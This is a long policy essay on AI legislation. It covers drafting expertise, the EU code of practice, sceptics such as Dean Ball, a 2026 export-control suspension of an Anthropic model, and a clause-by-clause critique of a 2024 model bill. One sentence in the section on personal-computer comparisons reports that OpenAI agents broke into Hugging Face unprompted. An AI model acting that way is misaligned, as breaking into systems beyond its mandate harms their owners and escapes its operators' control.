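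Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video game company. He led the House's bipartisan task force on AI with Ted Lieu, a Democrat who studied computer science, and its December 2024 report made 89 recommendations. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, has a master's in computer science and worked as a data scientist at Palantir. Their training helps Obernolte and Bores follow technical briefings and judge whether a bill is workable, but they still disagree about which laws are wise. Obernolte wants Congress to preempt much of the states' regulation of AI models, while Bores wrote the RAISE Act, one of the best-known state laws of that kind.

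### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union combined the two skills on a larger scale. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The act left the details to a code of practice, and the European Commission chose 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, in four working groups, to write it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Alexander Peukert, a law professor, co-chaired the work on copyright, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on companies' internal governance.

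Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society took part. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

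The code's reporting rule is more precise than the sample clause. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, so a breach can require a report even if it injures nobody. The deadlines reflect engineers' knowledge that a cyberattack spreads quickly, while it may take longer to establish that a model damaged someone's health.

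The chairs had an advantage that the author of a model bill lacks, because the AI Act had already settled who was in charge, what legal force a code would have and which penalties applied. The code is good evidence that researchers can write detailed rules alongside lawyers once a statute exists, but weaker evidence that they could have written the statute.

### How a bill can lose its purpose

The EU process also drew the most common complaint in AI safety about leaving a bill to specialists, that it comes back tidier and weaker. Campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl said that model developers had better access to the chairs than civil society did. Rights groups objected when the third draft made it optional for companies to consider some risks, including large-scale discrimination. Meta's refusal shows that the result was still too demanding for one large developer,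 but that does little to address the concern about discrimination.

Lawyers have professional reasons to narrow a text. If a rule applies only after someone is hurt, companies can see what it covers and courts can apply it easily, so it is easier to defend than a rule about "dangerous behaviour". But it also loses most of the value of an early warning. SB 53's injury requirement looks like this kind of narrowing, although legislators may equally have wanted it as a political compromise.

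One reader of *AI Safety Policy Needs to Train Legal Practitioners* worries that lawsuits make AI companies defensive and focused on compliance, which distracts them from whether a system is actually safe. The same reader wants experienced professionals who enter AI safety to rethink their methods instead of applying the old ones directly. Others in the discussion reply that the companies would do no better without lawsuits or regulation. They also argue over the EU's data protection officers, whom companies must appoint to advise on privacy law. The post's author thinks legislators meant the officers to make sure companies complied, but a practising officer answers that the law only lets them advise, and that companies frequently ignore the advice. If the legislators did want more than advice, a drafter who understood that aim should have given the officers power to block decisions.

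Collins and Evans recommend that when one group of experts can't speak the other's language, someone who can should represent the first group and make sure the combination of their expertise is "done with integrity". For an AI safety bill, that person would have to read each set of amendments and tell the researchers whether the text still does what they wanted.

SB 53 provides for this work to continue after enactment. Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, taking into account the views of academics, industry and open-source programmers. It must also consider whether a company can tell before training begins that the law will apply. The department can only recommend changes, so the Legislature would have to pass another bill to make them.

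## The case for restraint while so many AI bills are badly made

Sceptics of early AI laws say legislatures seldom go back to fix what they enact, so a state that regulates a fast-changing technology too soon will be stuck with its first guess. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes the fullest case for this view. He thinks machines will very probably surpass people in most kinds of mental work within 20 years, but he wants most AI legislation to wait because nobody yet knows what those machines will be like.

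### Guesses about the future

In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI risk, Ball said that regulation "invites path dependency", meaning that early choices restrict later ones. He gave the example of open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. A law that discouraged these models would do lasting damage if they stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, but they might also prove too dangerous to allow. Ball admits he doesn't know which will turn out to be true. He mainly fears that legislators who try to control AI will lock in a bad arrangement and so bring about the world they wanted to avoid.

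Ball is most persuasive on how models learn. Developers want models to pick up new skills on the job, as people do, and might achieve this by letting a model consult a very long record of its past work. Ball thinks the rules for such a model would differ little from today's. A model that instead changed its own weights as it worked would be much harder to govern, because a safety test before release would reveal little about its behaviour a month later. Anyone drafting a testing requirement now has to guess which design companies will choose.

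Eight of California's members of Congress also opposed SB 1047 as premature in August 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024), which disagreed with them. *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, from the conservative think tank AEI, objects that the bill would have imposed safety procedures that experts had not agreed on, for models that companies were still developing.

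Sceptics also compare AI models with personal computers. In Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, his first response to SB 1047, Ball asked whether Apple could guarantee that nobody would do serious harm with a MacBook it hadn't yet built. The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far* argues that it would have been ludicrous to prosecute Microsoft because a hacker called MafiaBoy used his PC to attack Yahoo, eBay and Amazon in 2000. The comparison also illustrates the problem of timing, since anyone who wrote a safety law for personal computers in the early 1980s, when most weren't connected to a network, would probably not have thought of such an attack.

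But a personal computer does no harm until someone misuses it. No one told the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to do so, so there was no hacker like MafiaBoy to prosecute.

Ball accepts early action when both the threat and the remedy are clear. Quantum computers will almost certainly be able to break existing encryption, so he approves of the federal standards for replacing it. For most of AI, he wants more certainty before legislating. He would bet his own money on his view of the future, but he doesn't think 60 or 70% confidence in it justifies a law that affects millions of people.

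### Regulators and interest groups

Ball also worries about creating a regulator because he expects that teachers, actors, therapists and others whose jobs are at risk from AI will use it for their own ends. The original SB 1047 would have set up a Frontier Model Division with the power to write further rules and charge developers fees to pay for its work. A teachers' union, for instance, might persuade a body created to prevent pandemics to restrict chatbots in schools as well. Ball points to Nevada and Illinois, which have banned chatbots from providing mental health services, and he believes therapists were behind those laws. If so, they got what they wanted without a frontier AI regulator, so the example is weak evidence that creating one would make things worse.

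Ball's examples of badly made laws are the EU's AI Act and a Colorado law modelled partly on it. By his account, the EU spent 110 pages telling companies to do a good job with AI, and when the companies asked what that meant, officials asked them the same question. Colorado went through the same cycle and kept postponing its law. Charlie Bullock, who studies frontier AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Colorado has since replaced the law with less onerous requirements. The replacement supports Ball's low opinion of the original law, but it also shows that a legislature can undo a mistake.

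Congress has also produced poorly drafted bills. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, criticises Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. To enforce the ban, chatbot companies would have to freeze every account until the user proved their age, perhaps with a government ID, which could link people's private conversations to their names. The magazine also criticises Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act because it would make developers submit frontier models to the Energy Department before release and could lead to nationalisation. Bullock, however, counts that act among the few federal bills that aren't timid. Sceptics call some bills badly made because they reject the bills' aims.

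### The urge to do something

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, thinks lawmakers are prone to "action bias", a preference for doing something over doing nothing. In *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, he rejects the idea, close to Green-Lowe's view of AI safety, that any law is better than no law. He warns of "zombie laws" that stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. For example, one rule requires truck drivers to put warning triangles around a parked truck, which a driverless truck can't do. Laws can also backfire quickly. When the United States began requiring sesame labels to protect people with allergies, many food producers added sesame to more products so they could list it on the label and be sure of complying.

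Frazier proposes three safeguards. A sunrise clause would delay enforcement until the agency was staffed and funded and companies understood their duties. A sunset clause would end the law after, say, two years unless the legislature renewed it. He also wants legislatures to run randomised trials, in which some AI developers follow one testing procedure and others follow another. Trials are the least promising, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and the disasters the tests are supposed to prevent are rare. A sunset clause is more useful, and it weakens the case for waiting, because a badly designed law does much less damage if it expires in two years.

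### The sceptics' own bill

Some sceptics draft bills too. In 2024 Ball and two co-authors published a model bill for Congress that would preempt state laws like SB 1047. One co-author announced it in the newsletter From the New World, writing that stopping SB 1047 was not enough and that such laws should be illegal, at least for states.

The bill would have created a "rebuttable presumption" that a user who misuses an AI model to hurt another person is liable for the harm. If the user could show that the harm came from a failure of the model, the developer might take on some or all of the blame. States could still have regulated particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes or medical software, because, according to the announcement, existing industries would have opposed preemption there.

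The bill has some of the faults that its authors saw in SB 1047. "Failure of the model" is vague. Ball had shown a few months earlier that GPT-4 would write a phishing email for a hacker posing as an IT director, and it is hard to say whether the model failed or the hacker misused it. The announcement also concedes that AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, would raise quite different questions of liability. Congress would still have written the presumption into federal law before anyone knew what those agents could do. The authors could reply that judges can adapt a loose standard as the technology changes, but supporters of SB 1047 could say the same about its requirement of reasonable care.

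Ball told readers in February 2024 that he was not a lawyer and might get legal nuances wrong. He was good at finding faults in other people's bills, but his own drafting had similar ones. He was also not a neutral judge of SB 1047, because he wanted Congress to forbid laws like it. He told 80,000 Hours that he entered the field partly to defend open-source AI because he feared concentrated power. In public he had talked more about innovation, because that argument made sense to more people at the time. His criticisms could still be correct, but someone reading them in 2024 would not have known his main reason for making them.

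### State laws and the wait for Congress

Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called in 2024 for Congress to preempt all state AI regulation. Frazier opposed New York's RAISE Act in 2025. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, sets out their objections and answers them. Frazier thought the act's fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, and that the state's attorney general lacked the resources to enforce it well. He also found words such as "appropriate" ambiguous and doubted there were enough independent auditors. Ball and Rozenshtein had raised similar problems with SB 1047. They added that one state may accept a different level of risk than the country as a whole would.

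Peter Salib teaches law at the University of Houston and is sceptical of AI regulation in general. In his reply, published by Lawfare and the Institute for Law & AI, he grants that the average AI bill is "horrible" and that the critics' points aren't exactly wrong, but he objects that most of them apply to any law. Every statute has some vague terms, every regulator has limited resources, and the same fine hurts a small company more than a large one. He thinks it makes sense to reject RAISE or SB 1047 and wait for Congress only if the critic can describe a better law and has reason to expect Congress to offer it. He thinks the three critics had done little of either.

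Salib also pointed out that one state safety law can't create a patchwork, and that other states might copy it. Other states did copy, and Bullock reports that the transparency rules in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical.

Salib's test works only for a bill that is better than nothing. Legislators should reject a harmful bill even if no better one is coming, and Ball's fear of lock-in is a reason to think an early law could be harmful. But the test shows the weakness of waiting for Congress. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and all three critics supported a ban of that kind. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, the proposal would have replaced targeted state rules with nothing. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

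Waiting worked better in California. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ball told a Lawfare podcast that making companies disclose their safety plans was a good idea. A year later he supported SB 53, which required that disclosure. He had also changed his mind about how soon the risks would arrive after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The release came within about a month of SB 1047's final amendments. Ball thinks the delay did little harm because no catastrophe occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. But one year without a disaster is weak evidence about a law against rare disasters, and California got its second bill because SB 1047's author and supporters tried again.

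### Fable 5

AI companies can face sudden regulation even when Congress passes nothing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks, and the White House began to take such risks more seriously. On 2 June it issued an executive order inviting developers to let the government review certain models for up to 30 days before release. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, points out that the order expressly created no licensing requirement.

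Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, against two of Anthropic's models. It ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a publicly available model of the same class. According to AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that officials had wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, and had in effect created a licensing regime.

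In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless gives an export lawyer's case for the order. He argues that export controls have always covered software as well as goods, and that a model whose safeguards foreign hackers could bypass is the kind of technology they exist to restrict. AI Village, a community of AI security researchers, accepted that governments may regulate AI companies but helped write an open letter asking for a more transparent process. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The White House had also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model.

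Bullock argues that without a statute, the executive branch will keep improvising. Even if officials were right about the danger, he writes, it apparently surprised them. They relied on powers not designed for frontier AI and gave Anthropic no due process. He adds that the government can't build a competent regulator in a few months, so Congress has to start before the danger is obvious. This is a strong reply to Ball, who thinks democratic governments are meant to react to problems rather than anticipate them.

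It is less clear that a new statute would have prevented the order. Bullock wants Congress to pass a revised version of the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, but none of the safety provisions he describes would limit the use of export controls. Ball could also cite the episode in his own favour, because officials took a power created for one purpose and used it for another. Bullock shares Ball's fear of lock-in, and opposes the draft as written partly because it might keep an inadequate 2026 framework in place indefinitely while preempting stronger state laws.

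### The sceptics in late 2026

By autumn 2026 sceptics faced more ambitious bills. Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), called that bill's measures some of the most radical in American history. After the November elections, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed regulation. But he noted that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, and he saw a chance for a light-touch law that addressed the main concerns. Even at Cato, the argument had partly moved from whether Congress should legislate to what kind of law it should pass.

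Ball's position changed more. Two years after drafting a bill to stop states from passing laws like SB 1047, he favoured letting states experiment with frontier AI laws, according to the show notes of The Cognitive Revolution's June 2026 podcast *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He still thought other state AI laws created a patchwork problem. OpenAI had just hired him to lead a new policy team ahead of its stock market listing (Dina, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, 2026). By October he was its head of strategic futures and urged a Harvard audience not to accept that machines would inevitably replace humans as the driving force in society, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

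In 2024 Ball objected to SB 1047 partly because it is very hard to guarantee that nobody will misuse a general-purpose tool, as he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). In September 2026 he wrote that experts could not, or soon would not be able to, give strong assurances that frontier systems won't do dangerous and unpredictable things. This time he concluded that countries should stop racing to build them and coordinate instead, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026). It is hard to tell how much his new job at OpenAI influenced him. Calling for an end to the race seems unlikely to help a company preparing to sell shares, but that same week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was open to slowing down.

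## Calibrated and partisan critics, and the dispute over a 2024 model bill

Ball's motives mattered because few of his readers could check his claims against a bill's text. The same difficulty caused an argument in April 2024, when Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy launched a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Libertarian analysts called the bill unconstitutional and authoritarian. A blogger who broadly supported it replied that AI safety had many hostile critics but nobody who could say how bad a given bill was.

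### The bill

In *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a web page dated 11 March, the Center for AI Policy invited congressional offices to use all or part of the text of its model bill. It announced the bill to the press four weeks later. No member of Congress had sponsored the bill by then, according to a Politico Pro story quoted in the forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

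The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) describes a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with powers over AI systems and the hardware that runs them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, published the most detailed public reading of the bill in *RTFB*. He supports this kind of regulation and is not a lawyer. According to him, the bill sorted AI systems into four tiers.

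| Level of concern | Initial definition | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 10^24 operations in the final training run | None |
| Medium | At least 10^24 operations, and not in a higher tier | Register a training plan, test every month, stop training at a score of 80% on any listed benchmark |
| High | Has a capability that could pose major security risks, or is at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
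| Extremely high | Agency to write one within 12 months | Agency to write deployment rules within 30 months |

The Center's starting threshold of 10^24 operations was low even then. Nine days after the launch, Meta released Llama 3, having trained the 70-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this version took 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6 × 10^24, operations. That is about six times the threshold, for a model anyone could download for free. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26, a hundred times higher than the Center's.

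A developer of a high-concern system would have needed separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment, and a new permit after any substantial change. Three randomly chosen human officials, called "AI Judges" in the bill, would have had 60 days to score each application. Developers of narrow tools such as weather forecasting could have used a form of under two pages. Anyone who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit would have risked 10 to 25 years in prison.

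The bill also made developers strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that nobody foresaw the model's misbehaviour. The President could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and the government could then seize a model's weights or halt all frontier development.

### What Mowshowitz wanted from critics

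Mowshowitz first heard of the bill from Will Duffield, a policy analyst at Cato, who called it an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz guessed from the wording that Duffield worked for Cato or Reason. He answered with one word, "Wolf", and then explained what he would have liked to hear instead.

He wanted critics to warn people when a bill is unconstitutional, unworkable, unreasonable or deeply unwise, and to specify which. He gave four imaginary examples. A court would readily strike down Bill 1001. Bill 1002 is unconstitutional in theory and doubtful in practice. The critic would personally strike down Bill 1003, but it will survive because the Supreme Court reads Congress's power over commerce very broadly. Bill 1004 is lawful but can't be implemented.

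In public debate, people most often miss the contrast between Bills 1002 and 1003. What the Constitution means and what judges will do are different questions. A libertarian lawyer may sincerely believe that half of federal regulation is unconstitutional while knowing that no court will agree. A company deciding whether to comply, or a legislator deciding whether to redraft, mostly needs a forecast of what judges will do.

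Mowshowitz also asked for calibration in both judgment and speech. A critic who privately gives a bill a 40% chance of being struck down but publicly calls it "abjectly unconstitutional" has good judgment, but readers see only the uncalibrated speech. He offered bonus points for giving probabilities, and double bonus points for saying how likely each bill is to pass, so that people know when to care. A bill with a 90% chance of losing in court needs little attention if it has a 1% chance of becoming law.

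A critic cries wolf when their condemnation of a bill doesn't change the chance that the bill is unconstitutional. Suppose that 20% of AI bills are unconstitutional. If a critic condemns every AI bill, a condemned bill still has a 20% chance of being unconstitutional, so readers have learned nothing. If another critic condemns 90% of the unconstitutional bills and 30% of the rest, a condemned bill has a 43% chance of being unconstitutional (0.18 divided by 0.42), so this critic is worth reading despite making mistakes.

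Mowshowitz thanked the people he was complaining about, said that their critiques often point to real problems, and called them much better than nothing. A social media post is also not the place for a full legal argument. Three months later, Inserra (2024) set out Cato's free-speech case against AI regulation at length in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*.

Some analysts do write the way he wanted. LawAI considered whether Republicans might offer Democrats a federal AI law in exchange for preempting state laws. It noted that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators and judged that there would most likely be no deal.

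### Prior restraint

Duffield's objection depends on whether the activities that need a permit are speech, and the four permits differ in this respect. A permit to run a data centre regulates machinery, much as a permit for a power station does. A rule against publishing a model's weights is far more vulnerable to the objection. Training falls in between because it resembles both research and manufacturing.

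The best precedent for Duffield is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a government licence to publish encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no judge to check them. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide again, so the ruling is not binding.

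In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order addressed what the program did rather than what it expressed. A court could apply the same reasoning to a permit that depended on whether a model could help build a bioweapon. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

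The R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* gives the libertarian answer that AI systems are "made of speech" because they are built out of words and numbers. This argument is too broad, because an aircraft's autopilot is also built out of words and numbers, yet federal regulators certify it before anyone flies with it.

If a court did find that a permit restricted speech, the bill would be hard to defend. The Supreme Court held in the film censorship case *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a censor who refuses a licence must go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof, whereas the Center's bill would leave the developer to appeal. The Court has also struck down licensing schemes that let officials refuse anyone they dislike, and this bill told the AI Judges to weigh an applicant's "reputation". Mowshowitz saw this danger without citing any legal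 authority, writing that the clause could be a prelude to denying Elon Musk a permit.

Later sceptics emphasised this point more than free speech. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argued in 2026 that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The sudden order against Fable 5 that year makes this worry hard to dismiss, although officials did not need a licensing law to issue it.

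Licensing AI models was "unprecedented" only in the narrow sense that no American law had required it. The government has licensed drugs and nuclear reactors for decades. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a research paper, had already discussed licences for frontier models, and according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated them that year.

So Duffield had found a serious weakness in the permits for weights and deployment. A calibrated critic would have said that the hardware permits would probably survive, that a court might well strike down the rules on publishing weights, and that nobody knew how judges would treat training. By that assessment, part of the text is roughly Mowshowitz's Bill 1002 and the rest is lawful.

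### Rulemaking and the 20% clause

Neil Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and is, as Reason notes, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. He called the bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had read in his career, and he posted the paragraphs that he thought would let the new agency avoid Congress and the courts, which allowed readers to check his claim. Mowshowitz had skipped that section as boilerplate and relied on a summary from Gemini, Google's AI model, which described the bill as keeping a balance of power.

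Several of the paragraphs concern the Congressional Review Act of 1996, under which Congress can cancel a new federal rule by joint resolution. Major rules normally take effect only after 60 days, so that Congress has time to review them. The Center's bill let the agency's head skip the wait when delay would increase a major security risk. This is less radical than Chilson implied, because existing law lets the president skip the wait by executive order in an emergency or for national security, and the bill copied much of that wording. The bill moved the power to a lower official but left Congress free to cancel the rule afterwards.

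The bill's next paragraph was much worse. Once Congress has cancelled a rule, the agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form without a new law, but the bill declared that a rule was not substantially the same if it changed at least one material threshold or consequence by 20%. If Congress cancelled a rule covering models above 10^25 operations, the agency could reissue it at 1.2 × 10^25. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so a 20% change amounted to about six weeks' growth.

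Mowshowitz conceded the point. He called the clause shenanigans and thought it should be removed. He suggested that an agency should instead label any rule that might resemble a rejected one, so that Congress could quickly reject it again. The drafters had a real problem, because the 1996 act doesn't define "substantially the same" and courts have given little guidance. But their solution gave the agency a way around Congress, which was a poor choice for a bill that Congress would have to pass.

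The clause also cited the wrong section of the U.S. Code. In the text that Mowshowitz quotes, it cites section 802(b)(2) of title 5, but the ban on reissuing a rule is in section 801(b)(2), which an essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog cites correctly. Section 802 deals with Congress's own procedure. Chilson doesn't mention the mistake in his complaint, and Mowshowitz repeated it. A lawyer in the Office of Legislative Counsel would probably have caught it.

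Chilson also quoted a statement, under the heading "Major questions doctrine", that Congress intended to give the agency broad authority. That doctrine calls for clear words from Congress, and the drafters provided them. An opponent could still argue that Congress had given away its lawmaking power, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute on that ground since 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in 2025.

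His complaint about the courts was sounder. Judges normally set aside a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily. Under this bill, if the agency tightened a definition or scoring criterion, a judge could weaken the rule only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. To meet the first test, a company would have to prove the absence of a danger that nobody knows how to measure. Rules that loosened the requirements got no such protection, so the agency would have found it easier to tighten requirements than to correct ones that were too strict. Mowshowitz first thought a judge would laugh at this, while Gemini predicted that courts would respect it. Congress can usually set the standard that courts apply, so Gemini's prediction was probably closer, although judges would still hear claims that a rule violated the Constitution.

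### Severability

Matt Mittelsteadt, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University, said the severability clause almost literally declared AI too scary for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz had not read this clause either until Mittelsteadt pointed it out.

The Center's clause was much longer than the usual single sentence. It began with a warning that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. It kept the rest of the act in force except where that would be "counterproductive" for reducing major security risks. It then instructed courts to amend the act to reduce those risks "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution", rather than strike a portion and leave the act ineffective.

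Those last words contradict Mittelsteadt's reading, since they make the clause subject to the Constitution's limits. Mowshowitz went further and called the clause good law. He liked the idea of Congress authorising judges to repair a statute in line with its purpose, though he added "if legal" and wondered whether he had misunderstood something.

Federal courts interpret laws and decline to enforce invalid ones, but they do not write new ones. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court refused to rewrite an internet indecency law to save it, and it has repeatedly said that such editing belongs to the legislature. Judges sometimes choose a strained reading if the text allows it, as they did in 2012 when they upheld the health insurance mandate as a tax. But they would not create a new permit system to replace an invalid one.

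A court would most likely have ignored the instruction to amend and severed the invalid part as usual, so the practical damage was small. The "counterproductive" test could have caused more trouble, because a judge would have had to decide whether a partial safety regime is more dangerous than none. Mittelsteadt had found a defective clause but misdescribed what was wrong with it, and Mowshowitz corrected the description without noticing the defect.

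### The charge of incompetence

According to Mowshowitz, Jeremiah Johnson, a co-founder of the Center for New Liberalism, called the bill terrible and abjectly incompetent and thought it would only hurt the cause of regulation. Mowshowitz suspected him of hoping people would believe this and so make it true.

He then sought a second opinion by sending the bill, without his own views, to someone who works on political causes unrelated to AI and has a record of getting things done behind the scenes. This person called it very professionally drafted and "a very good v1", but objected mainly to the new agency and thought an existing one would have handled the logistics and enforcement better.

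He sensibly withheld his own opinion, but one anonymous friend of a supporter is weak evidence. Apparently nobody asked the operative to check citations or case law, and a bill can look professional to a campaigner while containing clauses that no judge would follow. The advice about the agency has held up better, since FedScoop reported that Romney's bill of that December also relied on an existing department, Commerce. Using an existing department does not solve everything, though. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum post on a later bill, lists the many regulations that a single under secretary of Commerce would have to write.

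Mowshowitz asked on Twitter for others to read the bill, and only one person, Jules Robins, did so in response. Robins was delighted with the bill but found faults that none of the hostile critics had mentioned. The bill depended on having senior officials who believed in its purpose. It might miss developers who trained a model on scattered computers instead of one large cluster. A company could also describe a powerful model as a narrow forecasting tool to get lighter treatment.

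### Inexperience and disagreement

Duffield had remarked that the drafters were new to policy, and some of the faults do look like inexperience, such as the wrong citation and the order to judges to amend the act. Mowshowitz read the bill as requiring a developer registering a medium-concern model to supply its final benchmark scores before training it. The bill also required a new permit for added "features" without defining the term, and according to Gemini, a button for clearing the chat history might count. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit was a misdemeanour, but training one after being refused a permit was a felony, so a developer who expected a refusal was better off not applying.

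A shortage of money may have contributed to these mistakes. In autumn 2023 the Center asked for donations partly to hire researchers and lawyers to improve its legislative text, according to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*. Someone who knew where to look could have fixed any of the mistakes in an afternoon.

Better drafting could not have resolved the rest of the dispute. Duffield and Chilson did not want an agency that decides which models companies may train, however carefully the statute described it. Open-weight developers could not have accepted the criteria for deployment, which included monitoring a model after release and being able to shut it down, because nobody can do that once other people have copies. Mowshowitz openly acknowledged this and thought that any serious bill would have to ban the most dangerous open models. He concluded that opponents attacked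 the bill because it was well written for a purpose they opposed.

That is too generous about the writing, and the 20% clause fits neither group. Its drafters knew the Congressional Review Act well enough to look for a way around it. They seem to have made a political mistake rather than a legal one, by misjudging how the clause would look to members of Congress.

By July 2024 the Center was making narrower requests. Its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) concentrated on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. In April 2025 the Center released a milder version of the model bill. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the new version exempted anyone spending less than $1 billion on training, required independent auditors to check a model before the agency issued a deployment permit, and compensated innocent parties after an emergency. A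 training run of 10^24 operations cost perhaps $2 million in rented chips in 2024, so the new threshold was some 500 times higher. The Center did not say whether its critics had prompted the changes.

### Why partisan critics might be enough

Hostile critics found the two clauses that most needed attention, both of which the sympathetic reader had skipped. Anyone who thinks partisan critics are enough can cite this, along with a body of theory about biased advice.

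The political scientist Randall Calvert published the best-known result in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). He considered someone who must choose between two options and can hear a simple recommendation from an adviser with a known bias. That person can do better with a biased adviser than a neutral one, because a recommendation that goes against the adviser's bias is so informative.

A hypothetical legislator believes that 80% of AI safety bills are good and votes for any bill that is more likely good than bad. The numbers in this example are invented.

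| Critic | Share of bad bills condemned | Share of good bills condemned | Chance that a condemned bill is bad | Vote after condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile to AI bills | 100% | 60% | 29% | For |
| Neutral | 75% | 25% | 43% | For |
| Friendly to AI bills | 40% | 2% | 83% | Against |

Only the friendly critic can change the legislator's vote, because the legislator votes for the bill whatever the hostile or the neutral critic concludes. For a legislator who normally opposes AI bills, the reverse is true, and an endorsement from Cato would be more useful than one from Mowshowitz. By this logic, Mowshowitz's concession on the 20% clause is stronger evidence against the clause than Chilson's attack on it.

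Others have defended partisanship by analogy with a courtroom. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between well-informed parties with opposed interests can reveal the truth, provided the parties can conceal facts but not falsify them. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in *Advocates* (1999) that it can be cheaper to motivate two advocates than one impartial investigator, because an investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides may leave the decision unchanged and so look no more diligent than one who found nothing. The critics of the Center's bill divided the work in much this way, as libertarians looked for excessive power and Robins looked for loopholes.

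These are good arguments for keeping partisan critics, but weaker arguments for relying on them alone. Calvert's friendly critic misses 60% of the bad bills. A biased adviser is useful when his advice is surprising, but such advice is necessarily rare, and a legislator may wait years for Cato to endorse a licensing scheme. Calvert's adviser also gives only a yes or a no, whereas Mowshowitz wanted to know which clause was void and how likely a court was to agree. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that the further an adviser's aims are from the listener's, the less detail the adviser can credibly convey. A reader who knows that Duffield opposes all licensing can learn from his criticism that this is a licensing bill, but little about whether it is a bad one.

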